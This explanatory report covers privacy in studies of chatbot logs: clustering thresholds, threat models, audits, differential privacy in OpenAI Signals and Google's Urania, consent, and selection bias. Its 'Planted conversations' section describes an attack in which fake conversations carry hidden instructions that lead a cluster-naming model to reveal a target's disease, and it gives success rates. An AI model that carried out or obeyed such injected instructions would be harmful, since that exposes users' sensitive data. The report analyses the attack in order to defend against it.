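A cluster must also contain a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. If one person asks about the same lawsuit two hundred times, the system drops the cluster because it comes from only one account, even though it may have enough conversations. This protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides those problems from researchers.

A minimum group size gives no protection when everyone in it shares the sensitive fact. Suppose a table showed that all 120 ChatGPT users at one company had asked about finding a new job. Anyone who knew that a colleague used ChatGPT would learn that the colleague was thinking of leaving.

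Readers can also work out some of the numbers that a company withholds. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, sorted by how frustrated the user was. The published table lists 70% as "low" and 29% as "medium", and leaves out "high" because too few users fall into it. Since every conversation is in one of the three categories, readers can tell that exactly one is "high".

The subtraction works this well because the cluster is small. In a cluster of 10,000 conversations, a reader working from whole percentages could tell only that the missing category held between zero and 200. Statistical offices often deal with the problem by withholding a second category, so that subtraction no longer gives the missing number. Anthropic counts a recovered number as a privacy harm only if it leads to information about an identifiable person, group or organisation. In this example,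 the reader learns that somebody was very frustrated without learning who it was.

When Anthropic uses the system to find people who break its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the automated privacy review, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. A user who reads that the system is "privacy-preserving" could easily miss that these safeguards cover research but not enforcement.

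### Reviewing the clusters

Before anyone sees the clusters in a research study, a model reads their descriptions and removes those that contain private information. In its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic added a manual check of every cluster. Staff redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters in the Stanford study, 3.3% in the Oxford study and 1.8% in the study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Staff were also looking for poor-quality descriptions and tips on getting around Claude's safeguards, so these percentages don't show how often the automated review missed private information.

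A reviewer can spot a name or an address, but cannot know what each reader already knows. The description "a woman of 47 with a persistent cough" fits too many people for a stranger to identify her, but her neighbour might recognise her.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the automated review on 163 cluster descriptions that they had manipulated into revealing a target's disease. The reviewing model flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or locations, that age and gender were common facts, and that the medical details were generic. Each point was reasonable on its own, but the details in combination were enough to find the target. A stronger reviewing model made no difference.

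### Queries in a clean room

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by OpenAI economists and academic co-authors, posed a harder privacy problem because comparing use across occupations meant linking people's accounts to employment records. The linked data would have been far more sensitive than either source alone.

The researchers used a data clean room, a controlled system that runs approved queries on linked data and releases only group results. Each group had to contain at least 100 users. The researchers could ask how often people in an occupation used ChatGPT for work, but they could not look up an individual or take the linked records out of the system.

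Even with a 100-user minimum, someone can learn about one person by comparing two permitted answers. Suppose one query shows that 101 accountants sent 5,050 work messages in a month, and another shows that the 100 of them outside Wyoming sent 5,010. Both groups meet the minimum, but subtraction reveals that the one accountant in Wyoming sent 40 messages. To catch this, whoever approves the queries has to check each new request against earlier ones, which gets harder as the number of queries grows.

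OpenAI's fixed labels avoid one risk of Anthropic's clusters, because they include no free-text description that could reveal a secret. Annamalai and colleagues agree that open-ended leaks are unlikely in OpenAI's system. They argue that an attacker could still use fake accounts to raise a small group to 100 users, but they have not tested this attack. It would probably be harder in a clean room, because the fake accounts would also need matching employment records.

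### Anthropic's threat model

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Anthropic published one in August 2026 for the data it shares with outside researchers. It covers four harms.

| Harm | What an adversary learns | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage | That a specific person used Claude, or what they discussed | A named person talked to Claude about being bankrupt |
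| Attribute disclosure | A sensitive fact about an identifiable person | Somebody has a serious illness |
| Small-group disclosure | A fact about the members of a small, recognisable group | Something sensitive about one local congregation |
| Organisational disclosure | An identifiable organisation's private activity | A company's plans for an unannounced product |

The adversary is a "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do so. Anthropic borrowed this idea from the UK's data protection regulator. It also assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models, knows how the system works, and has the study's questions and all its published results.

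An intruder can succeed without narrowing the data down to one person. Anthropic compares two clusters that each point to the same twenty people. Identifying the group hardly matters if the cluster is about swimming, but it could do real damage if the cluster is about ending a relationship.

For the standard that a release has to meet, Anthropic took three tests from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators:

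- Isolation: no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person.
- Linkage: nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- Inference: the data does not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

The three tests come from the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They will probably remain recognisable in the final version, since all three were already in a 2014 opinion from European regulators, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. The tests matter to companies because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous data.

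Anthropic's position on recovered numbers is hard to reconcile with the isolation test. In the frustration example, the cluster's topic and "high" frustration together describe exactly one conversation, and therefore one user. On a literal reading of the test, that is a unique combination of attributes. Anthropic could reply that nobody can tell whose conversation it was, but that argument concerns linkage, not isolation. Withholding the second category would be safer.

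The threat model also limits the intruder's knowledge to what a member of the public could reasonably find out. This excludes much of what an employer, a former spouse or a close friend knows. These people may have the strongest reasons to look for someone in the data, and they need far fewer clues to recognise that person.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing its clusters, Anthropic gave them and the threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or find any other breach of the threat model, and Anthropic offered more credits if needed.

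The team identified nobody and found no breach, but it was highly confident in linking one cluster to a popular open-source project. The cluster's description included some of the distinctive wording that can recur across conversations when many unrelated people use the same software. Anthropic did not redact the cluster, because knowing that some Claude users work with a popular tool does not expose any of them. A description could in principle reveal a company's internal tool in the same way, but Anthropic considers this very unlikely because many unrelated users would have to be using the tool and the pilot excluded business accounts.

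In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat distinctive wording less often. It will also run the Imperial team's linking method on future releases before publishing them.

This is decent evidence that a capable stranger would struggle to identify anyone from these three studies, but weaker evidence that the automated safeguards work, because staff had already checked every cluster by hand. Anthropic found the pilot slow and labour-intensive, and a larger programme might not be able to check as thoroughly.

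The Imperial team worked only from finished results, so it did not test whether someone could tamper with a study by feeding conversations into it. The audit also did not cover Anthropic's internal uses of the system, the security of its servers, or data from business customers.

### Planted conversations

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their copy of the system by tampering with its input. Their attacker knows a few facts about the target, such as age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. The attacker submits conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the models that will process them. If the attack works, the planted conversations join the target's in a cluster and bring that cluster up to the minimum size. The instructions then cause the model that names the cluster to include the disease in the name.

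The researchers mixed each invented medical conversation with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. They report that when the system ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, the attacker could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases with almost no wrong answers. With Claude models, the attacker got a confident answer for 17% of the targets, and every one was correct.

The attack also succeeds less often in larger studies. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The studies in Anthropic's pilot used about 250,000 conversations each.

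Sampling reduces the risk further. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 100. The target's conversation then has a 1% chance of being in the study, and the attacker has to submit thousands of fakes to get a few dozen into the sample. With the 2% success rate, the chance of exposing a particular conversation would be about 1 in 5,000.

Anthropic thinks an outsider could carry out such an attack by planting conversations, but that it would be far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes a sample's dates only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were going to ask. It also dismisses the risk of a malicious researcher, because researchers never run queries themselves and Anthropic reviews their study designs.

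Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic has not considered the two together. A researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn the questions in advance and plant matching conversations. They add that malicious users reportedly already send Claude huge numbers of automated conversations. In their view, a system that exposes even a few people with certainty has failed, however well it protects everyone else.

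Anthropic is probably right that the risk is tiny for most users. But Annamalai and colleagues have found a gap in the threat model, and it will matter more if Anthropic opens the programme to many more researchers. An audit could test this gap safely by planting invented target conversations in a trial run and giving the attackers inside knowledge of the study.

Several measures would partly defend against the attack. Anthropic told the researchers that it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in summaries and cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on access to the system. Higher minimums would force an attacker to create more accounts. Deleting near-identical conversations would stop a crude version of the attack, though the researchers got around this by varying the wording. A mathematical guarantee of privacy would require adding random noise, which Tamkin and colleagues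 thought difficult to apply to written descriptions.

In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy consultant's blog, Ted criticised Anthropic for calling the system privacy-preserving without defining the attackers it was supposed to stop. Ted conceded that formal guarantees might be unnecessary in practice, partly on the assumption that Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since defined these attackers, but it has also put the cluster results from all three pilot studies online.

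### Did users agree to this?

Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations for patterns and trends. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio extracts general patterns and omits private details. Neither includes a request for users' consent to a particular study. Someone who lost their temper with Claude in April 2026 could be included, without ever hearing about it, in Oxford's research on how people feel when they use Claude.

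Some samples depend on users' choices about training. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic drew only on people who had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. Anthropic describes no such restriction for the Stanford and Oxford studies. OpenAI excludes people who have opted out of training from its Signals dataset. However, these settings don't let a user allow training but refuse to have a university study their conversations.

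Aggregation limits what other people can learn about a user, but it cannot replace consent, because it gives the user no say in what happens to their words. Someone might reasonably object to a study's purpose even if nobody could ever identify them.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find the system invasive. They respond by being open about how it works, publishing findings for the public's benefit and listening to civil society groups, some of which they consulted while building it. They also compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. In an appendix, Anthropic adds that sharing no data would leave society to face the changes AI brings without knowing what is happening. Anthropic doesn't regard facts about large groups as a privacy harm. For example, learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs doesn't expose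 any of those users.

This is a good argument that the research is useful and the risk to each person is small, but users still have no say in whether their conversations are used. A separate setting for research would give them that choice, though the sample would become less representative if many people opted out.

The interviews that Li examined show that explicit consent has problems too. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that participants had known their answers would be public. The company told Li that it had advised people not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the script for the general workforce interviews also contained the promise that "anything you share won't be personally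 attributed to you". Participants could easily have taken this to mean that nobody could identify them.

Li asked Anthropic to take the transcripts down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. By early January 2026, Anthropic had only clarified the dataset's description to say that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts.

Privacy policies and opt-outs do not cover people whom users mention in a conversation. The medical chats in WildChat include questions about a six-year-old's test results and an eight-month-old's convulsions. Users have at least accepted the company's terms, but the children, parents or colleagues they ask about may not know that the conversation took place.

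## Protecting privacy with calibrated noise

Minimum group sizes did not protect the accountant in Wyoming, whose 40 messages were revealed when someone subtracted one permitted answer from another. Differential privacy counters such attacks by adding random noise to every published figure, which sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single record. OpenAI uses it for Signals with almost no loss of accuracy, but it greatly reduces accuracy in Google's application to written summaries of conversations. Both guarantees cover one message or one conversation, not everything a person has typed.

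### What the guarantee means

Call the method that produces the published tables M. Because M adds random noise, running it twice on the same data gives slightly different tables. Now take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

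In words, any result must be about equally likely with or without the record. Epsilon (ε) sets how far apart the two probabilities can be, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. As Annamalai and colleagues explain, the definition limits how well any adversary can tell the two datasets apart, whatever attack they use.

OpenAI set ε = 2 for Signals. Leaving δ aside, this means the published tables could justify multiplying someone's odds that a particular message is in the data by at most e², or about 7.4. Someone who starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, could reach at most about 7%, and someone who starts at 50% could reach 88%. If they already know that the message exists and want to know which of two topics it was about, the odds could rise by a factor of up to 7.4 × 7.4, or about 55, because changing a message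 amounts to removing one and adding another.

Two properties make the definition practical. If a company publishes two sets of figures from the same records, the epsilon for both together is the sum of their separate epsilons. And once the noise is added, no later computation on the published figures can weaken the guarantee.

### The noise in OpenAI Signals

According to its February 2026 documentation for version 1.0 of the dataset, OpenAI set δ to 1/N, where N is the number of messages eligible users sent in the period. This is a fairly loose choice, since a system that published one random message in full would also satisfy it, but OpenAI's method of adding noise to counts does not expose messages in this way.

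The amount of noise depends on how much one message can change the tables. There are 24 sets of tables, such as topics by month or work use by subscription plan, and a message adds to at most one cell in each. No message comes from both India and the United States, so OpenAI calculates that one message can affect 21 of the 24. (The list of tables suggests 20, made up of 11 worldwide sets and nine for India, so OpenAI adds slightly more noise than it needs to.) Each message also has a weight that corrects for uneven sampling across days, and the weight never exceeds 1.5. The largest possible change to all the tables together, called the sensitivity, is therefore:

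Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = 1.5 × √21 ≈ 6.87

OpenAI adds a random number to each count, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. It then turns the noisy counts into shares. To provide the guarantee, σ has to be large enough that:

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

OpenAI then makes an allowance for sampling. It classifies only 100,000 messages a month, so almost any given message is absent from the tables, and this uncertainty protects it before OpenAI adds any noise. If s is the fraction of messages in the sample, OpenAI can put weaker values into the noise formula and still meet its original target:

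ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s

The documentation does not give N or σ. The results below assume 75 billion eligible messages a month, an equal chance of selection for each, and the smallest σ that satisfies the formula. The sample would then contain one message in 750,000.

| | Without the allowance | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon in the noise formula | 2 | 15.4 |
| Delta in the noise formula | 1 in 75 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
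| Standard deviation of the noise | About 22 messages | About 2.4 messages |

The result hardly depends on the guess about volume. With half as many messages, the standard deviation would be about 2.5.

Either amount of noise is small next to ordinary sampling error. If 10% of messages are about some topic, a sample of 100,000 will contain about 10,000 of them, give or take 95 by chance. Noise of 2.4 messages leaves the combined error at 95, and even noise of 22 would raise it only to 97. OpenAI's privacy guarantee therefore barely affects the accuracy of worldwide shares, and this would be true even without the allowance, though the allowance does matter for small groups.

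### Why the sample has to stay secret

The allowance works only if an attacker doesn't know which messages OpenAI sampled. If the attacker knows a message is in the sample, only ε′ applies. An epsilon of 15.4 lets the odds shift by a factor of about 4.8 million, which is almost no guarantee of privacy.

The noise still gives a little protection in that case. One message can move the tables by up to 6.87, nearly three times the standard deviation of the noise. Consider an attacker who knows every other message in the sample, sees the exact noisy counts, and initially thinks a particular message is as likely to be in the sample as not. In the worst case, this attacker would guess correctly about 92% of the time. The published tables reveal less than the exact noisy counts would, because OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places. In a worldwide monthly table, one rounding step equals 100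 messages, which hides far more than the noise does.

The assumption is reasonable for people who only download the tables, because they have no obvious way to find out which messages were in the sample. It is weaker for OpenAI's staff, or for anyone who steals the sample. According to the February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* page, the company draws its 100,000 messages from a larger table that is itself a sample. Someone who could see that table would be less uncertain about which messages were drawn, and the allowance depends on that uncertainty.

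### One message is not one person

The guarantee in the documentation covers a single message. But according to the February web page, the noise hides the presence of "any single individual (or small group)", which is a much stronger claim. The current page, credited to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), relies on the data dictionary for the explanation.

In the example of the accountant in Wyoming, if the clean room had added noise of 2.4 messages to both answers, subtracting one from the other would give 40, plus or minus about 3.4. Nobody could tell whether the accountant had sent 40 messages or 41, but it would still be obvious that they used ChatGPT a good deal for work.

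In general, each additional message multiplies the limit on the odds. At ε = 2, the limit is 7.4 for one message, about 55 for two and about 22,000 for five. The formal guarantee therefore gives no useful protection to someone who sends hundreds of messages a month.

The actual risk from Signals is much smaller than that suggests, again because of sampling. Someone who sends 300 messages a month has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of having any of them in that month's sample. If a company published noisy counts of all its conversations, its users would not have this protection, and the difference between protecting a single message and protecting a person would matter a lot.

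The standard remedy is to limit how much each person can contribute. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that adds up everything one user has written about a fixed list of concepts, scales the total down if it exceeds a cap, and sets the amount of noise according to the cap. The privacy guarantee then covers everything a person writes, however much that is. Razeghi tested the system on Amazon and Yelp reviews, so it is not clear how well it would work on chatbot logs. A cap also gives heavy users less weight, so figures that would otherwise measure the share of messages come closer to measuring the share of people.

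For Signals, OpenAI could cap each month's sample at one message per person. This would probably discard very little data, since few people appear twice in a sample this thin. On the assumptions above, protecting everyone who sends up to 300 messages a month at ε = 2 would then require noise of about 4.2 messages instead of 2.4, which would still be too small to notice in the worldwide figures. The guarantee would be far closer to the one promised on the web page, although it would cover one month at a time, so each person's privacy loss would still add up across months.

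### Small states and rare topics

The noise is the same size in every cell, so it distorts small counts the most. The table shows the error for a topic that makes up 10% of a group's messages. It leaves out the noise in the group's total, which has a smaller effect.

| Messages in the group | Messages on the topic | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Combined error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
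| 100,000 | 10,000 | 95 | 2.4 | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 1 point |
| 50 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 6 points |

With only 50 messages, a true share of 10% could easily come out as 4% or 16%. Sampling error is larger than the added noise in cells with more than about six messages, and smaller in cells with fewer. Without the sampling allowance, noise of 22 messages would make the last row useless and the middle row much less reliable.

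OpenAI warns that series such as topics by state use small subsets of the data and vary more. It combines rare work activities into an "Other" category, and the launch report for Signals promised state figures only "where privacy thresholds allow". These measures keep the least reliable numbers out of the tables, but they also make the data least useful to policymakers in small states or those interested in unusual occupations.

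The current version, 3.0, came out in October 2026 and extends the monthly data to September 2026. OpenAI now bases its figures for US states on messages from January 2025 to September 2026, while version 1.0 used only messages from 2025. If the monthly samples are still the same size, the extra nine months cut the sampling error for each state by about a quarter. But each state figure now averages over 21 months, during which ChatGPT changed considerably.

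New versions can also weaken privacy. If OpenAI adds fresh noise to the July 2024 figures each time it reissues them, a reader can average the versions to remove some of the noise, and the total epsilon reaches 6 after three releases. Reissuing the old noisy figures unchanged would not weaken privacy further. The noise calculation above applies to version 1.0, and OpenAI may have changed the settings since.

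### Urania: summaries written from keywords

Adding noise to a count is easy, but there is no obvious way to add it to a sentence. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, found a way round this at Google. Their system summarises and embeds each conversation much as Anthropic's does, but it groups and describes the conversations differently:

1. A private version of k-means adds noise while it looks for the cluster centres. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre, but these assignments stay inside the system.
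2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that fall below a minimum.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
4. A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversation.

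The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on any model following instructions. A hidden command in a conversation to reveal somebody's disease can at most change which five words the model picks from the list, and the noise is already calibrated to account for that change.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chats. They measured the share of the copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each epsilon below is the total for the clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

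| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

This is a severe loss, and the better results are labelled as offering little protection. An epsilon of 17 lets the odds shift by a factor of 24 million. Even the "high privacy" setting allows a factor of about 150, and at that setting the number of clusters has fallen from roughly 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mostly to the private clustering, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise grows and puts some of them where there are no conversations. They could not tell which topics disappeared.

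Other results look better for Urania but are less convincing. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversation, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. But when the model graded the summaries separately, both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5, so even the preferred summaries were poor. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The Clio copy put this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice such losses more readily than a model does.

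Another experiment tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. With only 200 runs, that gap could easily be chance, so the experiment adds little to the argument for Urania's privacy, which rests on the proof.

### Urania on real conversations

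Google has since used Urania on its own traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited pictures. It reports a total epsilon of at most 0.04 and a delta of zero, so including or removing any one conversation can shift the odds of a given result by only about 4%. This is a far stricter limit than the one in Signals. The analysis also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

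An epsilon this small would normally ruin the clusters, yet the study has 831 of them. Sampling probably explains this. Google selected each conversation at random from a much larger number, which allows the same kind of adjustment that OpenAI makes. If Google made this adjustment, its guarantee also depends on keeping the sample secret.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the labels by reading conversations, and they describe the results as directional, but some of their tables look more precise than that. In one ranking of countries, 29.1% of Estonian conversations and 29.0% of Finnish ones specify where something should go in the picture. A country needed only a little over 100 such conversations to be included. At 29%, that means about 350 conversations in all, with a sampling error of 2.4 points. For countries near that minimum, a gap of 0.1 points is too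 small to distinguish from sampling error, even before accounting for any privacy noise.

### Attempts to recover the lost detail

Two newer systems from Google researchers avoid private clustering. In *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts a few keywords from each document. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps only the keywords whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. A model then proposes topics based on those keywords, sorts the documents into the topics, and repeats the process within each one. Adding more noise leaves fewer keywords and makes the topics broader, whereas it makes Urania's clusters close to random.

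In tests at epsilons of 0.1, 1 and 10, a judging model could match documents to CALLIOPE's topics more easily than to Urania's, even though Urania had twice the privacy budget at each setting. CALLIOPE cost about $175 on the largest dataset, compared with $40 for Urania. The test data consisted of short queries, tweets, film reviews and news articles, which are easier to sort than long conversations that change subject. If no keywords survive, the model proposes topics from its own general knowledge, and the list can look sensible without reflecting what anyone asked.

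*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and publishes an artificial table. It turns the questions analysts want to answer into columns, such as the user's task and the type of reply, then generates invented rows with roughly the same patterns as the real ones. This preserves combinations that a list of clusters loses, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Rare categories are again the difficulty because their counts fall below the privacy threshold, so SHIP uses a model to guess which ones are missing.

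On WildChat at ε = 1, a model that saw only SHIP's output answered 63% of factual questions correctly, compared with 6% for Urania. Chen and colleagues concede that the comparison favours SHIP, because they built it to answer questions, whereas Urania is meant for exploration. SHIP's score also fell to 53% at ε = 5, where the lower noise should have improved it. This suggests that many of the errors come from something other than privacy protection, perhaps the categories the models happened to choose.

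Both systems protect each record separately. Liu and colleagues left protecting all of a person's records together to future work, and Cohen and colleagues later did the same.

### Formal guarantees or thresholds

Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* argues that safeguards like Clio's are hard to audit and may stop working as the models behind them change. Since a test on one version of Claude is weak evidence of how the next will behave, it helps that a privacy guarantee based on added noise can be proved for any model. The guarantee also holds against planted conversations, the attack that worked on a copy of Anthropic's system, because it would be the same for a target's conversation even if the attacker had written all the others.

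Anthropic's case for thresholds is that they preserve detail. Tamkin and colleagues tested their safeguards by experiment instead of proving that they work, which allowed them to get specific descriptions of what people were doing. A researcher looking for a new kind of misuse, or an unexpected use in schools, would learn much more from 3,700 clusters than from 300. Noise removes rare topics first, and researchers often do exploratory studies to find those topics.

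Formal privacy guarantees can also be weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests. An epsilon of 17 proves very little, and calling a figure differentially private means almost nothing without stating the epsilon and the protected unit. The noise also doesn't hide facts about groups. Noise equivalent to two or three messages would not have protected the 120 colleagues who were all looking for a new job.

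The proof also assumes that the company runs the method it describes, and Signals users have to trust OpenAI to do so. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the noise inside secure hardware that lets outsiders detect violations without the company's cooperation.

The case for adding noise to tables with fixed categories is strong, since Signals shows that doing so loses almost no accuracy at the national or worldwide level. The choice is harder for written summaries. Current private systems lose too much detail to replace Anthropic's clusters for exploration, but anyone who publishes such clusters without noise is relying on nobody finding a better attack.

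## Who and what is missing from the data

The noise in OpenAI Signals barely affects its worldwide figures, and a sample of 100,000 messages a month keeps sampling error small. But these error estimates cover only the messages that OpenAI could have sampled. Selection bias arises when the people or conversations in the data differ from those the claim is about. It can be many times larger than sampling error, and a bigger sample does not reduce it.

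### A formula for the bias

Suppose an analyst wants the average of some quantity y over a population, which could consist of workers or of conversations. Let S be 1 for each member of the population that is in the data and 0 for each one that is missing. Then:

(mean of y among the observed) − (mean of y in the population) = Cov(S, y) / P(S = 1)

The left side is the selection bias. P(S = 1) is the fraction of the population in the data. Cov(S, y) is the covariance of S and y, which is the mean of S × y minus the mean of S times the mean of y. It is positive if members with high values of y are more likely to be in the data, negative if they are less likely, and zero if inclusion is unrelated to y.

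The formula follows from the definition of covariance. S × y is zero for every missing member, so its mean is P(S = 1) times the mean of y among observed members. The covariance of S and y is therefore P(S = 1) times the bias, and dividing by P(S = 1) gives the formula.

Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers have computing jobs, and 200 of the 1,000 use a chatbot, including 50 of the computing workers. Computing workers make up 25% of the chatbot's users but only 6% of the workforce, a gap of 19 percentage points. The covariance gives the same figure. If y is 1 for a computing job and 0 for any other, its covariance with chatbot use is 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.038, and dividing by 0.2, the share of workers who use the chatbot, gives a bias of 0.19.

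The formula does not include the number of records. The error depends on how strongly inclusion is related to y, and when the data cover a small fraction of the population, even a weak relationship can cause a large error. Suppose 30% of all AI conversations are about work, a dataset covers 1% of all conversations, and the correlation between being in the dataset and being about work is 0.05. Work conversations would then make up 53% of the dataset, even though most researchers would call that correlation negligible.

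A company can't calculate the covariance from its own logs, because it has no values of y for the missing people and conversations. Any estimate of the bias has to rely on outside evidence or an assumption.

### From the population to the sample

Some people and conversations are excluded at each of several stages before a sample is published, and the total bias is the sum of the biases from each stage. Some of these biases can offset each other. For example, leaving out employers' accounts lowers the measured share of work use, while leaving out teenagers probably raises it.

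Many people rarely or never use AI. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Gallup poll which found that 40% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in 2025, but only 19% used it weekly and 8% daily. The paper itself studies Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant aimed mainly at businesses, and compares its use with an estimate of what the whole workforce does. Handling objects and general physical activity account for 23% of all labour but almost none of the use. Getting information and making decisions account for more than a quarter of what users were trying to do, but only 6% of labour.

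The lack of data on non-users matters most for claims about AI's effects, because non-users are the natural comparison group. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares relying on platform data to "studying smoking's effects using only data from cigarette purchasers".

People who give up on a chatbot also disappear from its logs. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that the conversations of people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those of newer users. Controlling for the task and other differences reduced the gap to 3 to 4 points. People may improve with practice, or, as the company acknowledges, those who got poor results may have left before Anthropic drew its sample.

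Who appears in the data also depends on which chatbot the logs come from. Women made up 12% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their logs for the June edition. On ChatGPT, people with typically feminine names made up more than half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The two measures are not equivalent, since Anthropic's respondents chose to answer a survey and had at least five recent sessions, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

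Companies decide which of their own products to include. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* acknowledges that its ATLAS study leaves out a lot, including products with billions of users.

| Dataset | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|
| Signals, individual (OpenAI) | Enterprise and education accounts; Codex, its agent |
| ATLAS v1.0 (Google) | Workspace, Translate, AI Overviews, enterprise platforms, agentic coding |
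| Copilot Usage Report (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | Anyone signed in to a business or school account |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Counts and colleagues) | Educational institutions; data under Microsoft's EU Data Boundary; edits and summaries made directly in documents and emails |
| Economic Index (Anthropic) | API traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |

The study in the fourth row describes "global enterprise users" but leaves out the data that Microsoft keeps separate for European customers, which matters for officials in Brussels.

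OpenAI's Signals data covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which includes minors who claim to be adults and apparently excludes adults who never gave an age. *How People Use ChatGPT* also left out users who were logged out, had deleted their accounts, had opted out of training or had been banned by OpenAI. Each omission probably biases the results. People who handle confidential documents have more reason than most to opt out, so the measured share of work use may be too low. Leaving out banned users would lower any estimate of misuse.

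The last filter is sampling. For the Copilot Usage Report, Microsoft sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations a day. If Mondays are twice as busy as Sundays, a daily sample of constant size is twice as likely to include any given Sunday conversation as any given Monday one. Without a correction, the pooled results will overrepresent weekend leisure use. OpenAI uses daily weights to correct for uneven sampling.

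A short sampling period can also be unrepresentative. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample to 12% in its February 2026 sample. Anthropic attributes some of the drop to students in several countries being on holiday, and some of the change in the mix of conversations to an influx of casual users. A reader with only those two samples might have concluded that students were leaving Claude. Anthropic now samples conversations every day.

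### Comparing the products

The published figures for coding, writing and work differ greatly between products. No single month has figures for every product, so the table uses the closest periods available.

| Product | Period | Work | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Mid-2025 | 27% | 4% (programming) | About 40% of work messages |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | About 46% | 35% (tasks from computing and mathematical jobs) | No comparable figure |
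| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | No single figure | About 17% (code and technical outputs) | About a third (documents, presentations and other written products) |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | February 2026 | 82% to 89% | 14% (technical help) | Almost 25% (editing text alone) |
| Google's conversational products | April 2026 | Under 14% | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

ChatGPT's programming share comes from Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. Fox Business' *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats* reported that 86% of conversations were outside formal workplaces, so Google's work share is the remaining 14%. Claude.ai's work share is calculated by subtracting personal use and coursework from the total.

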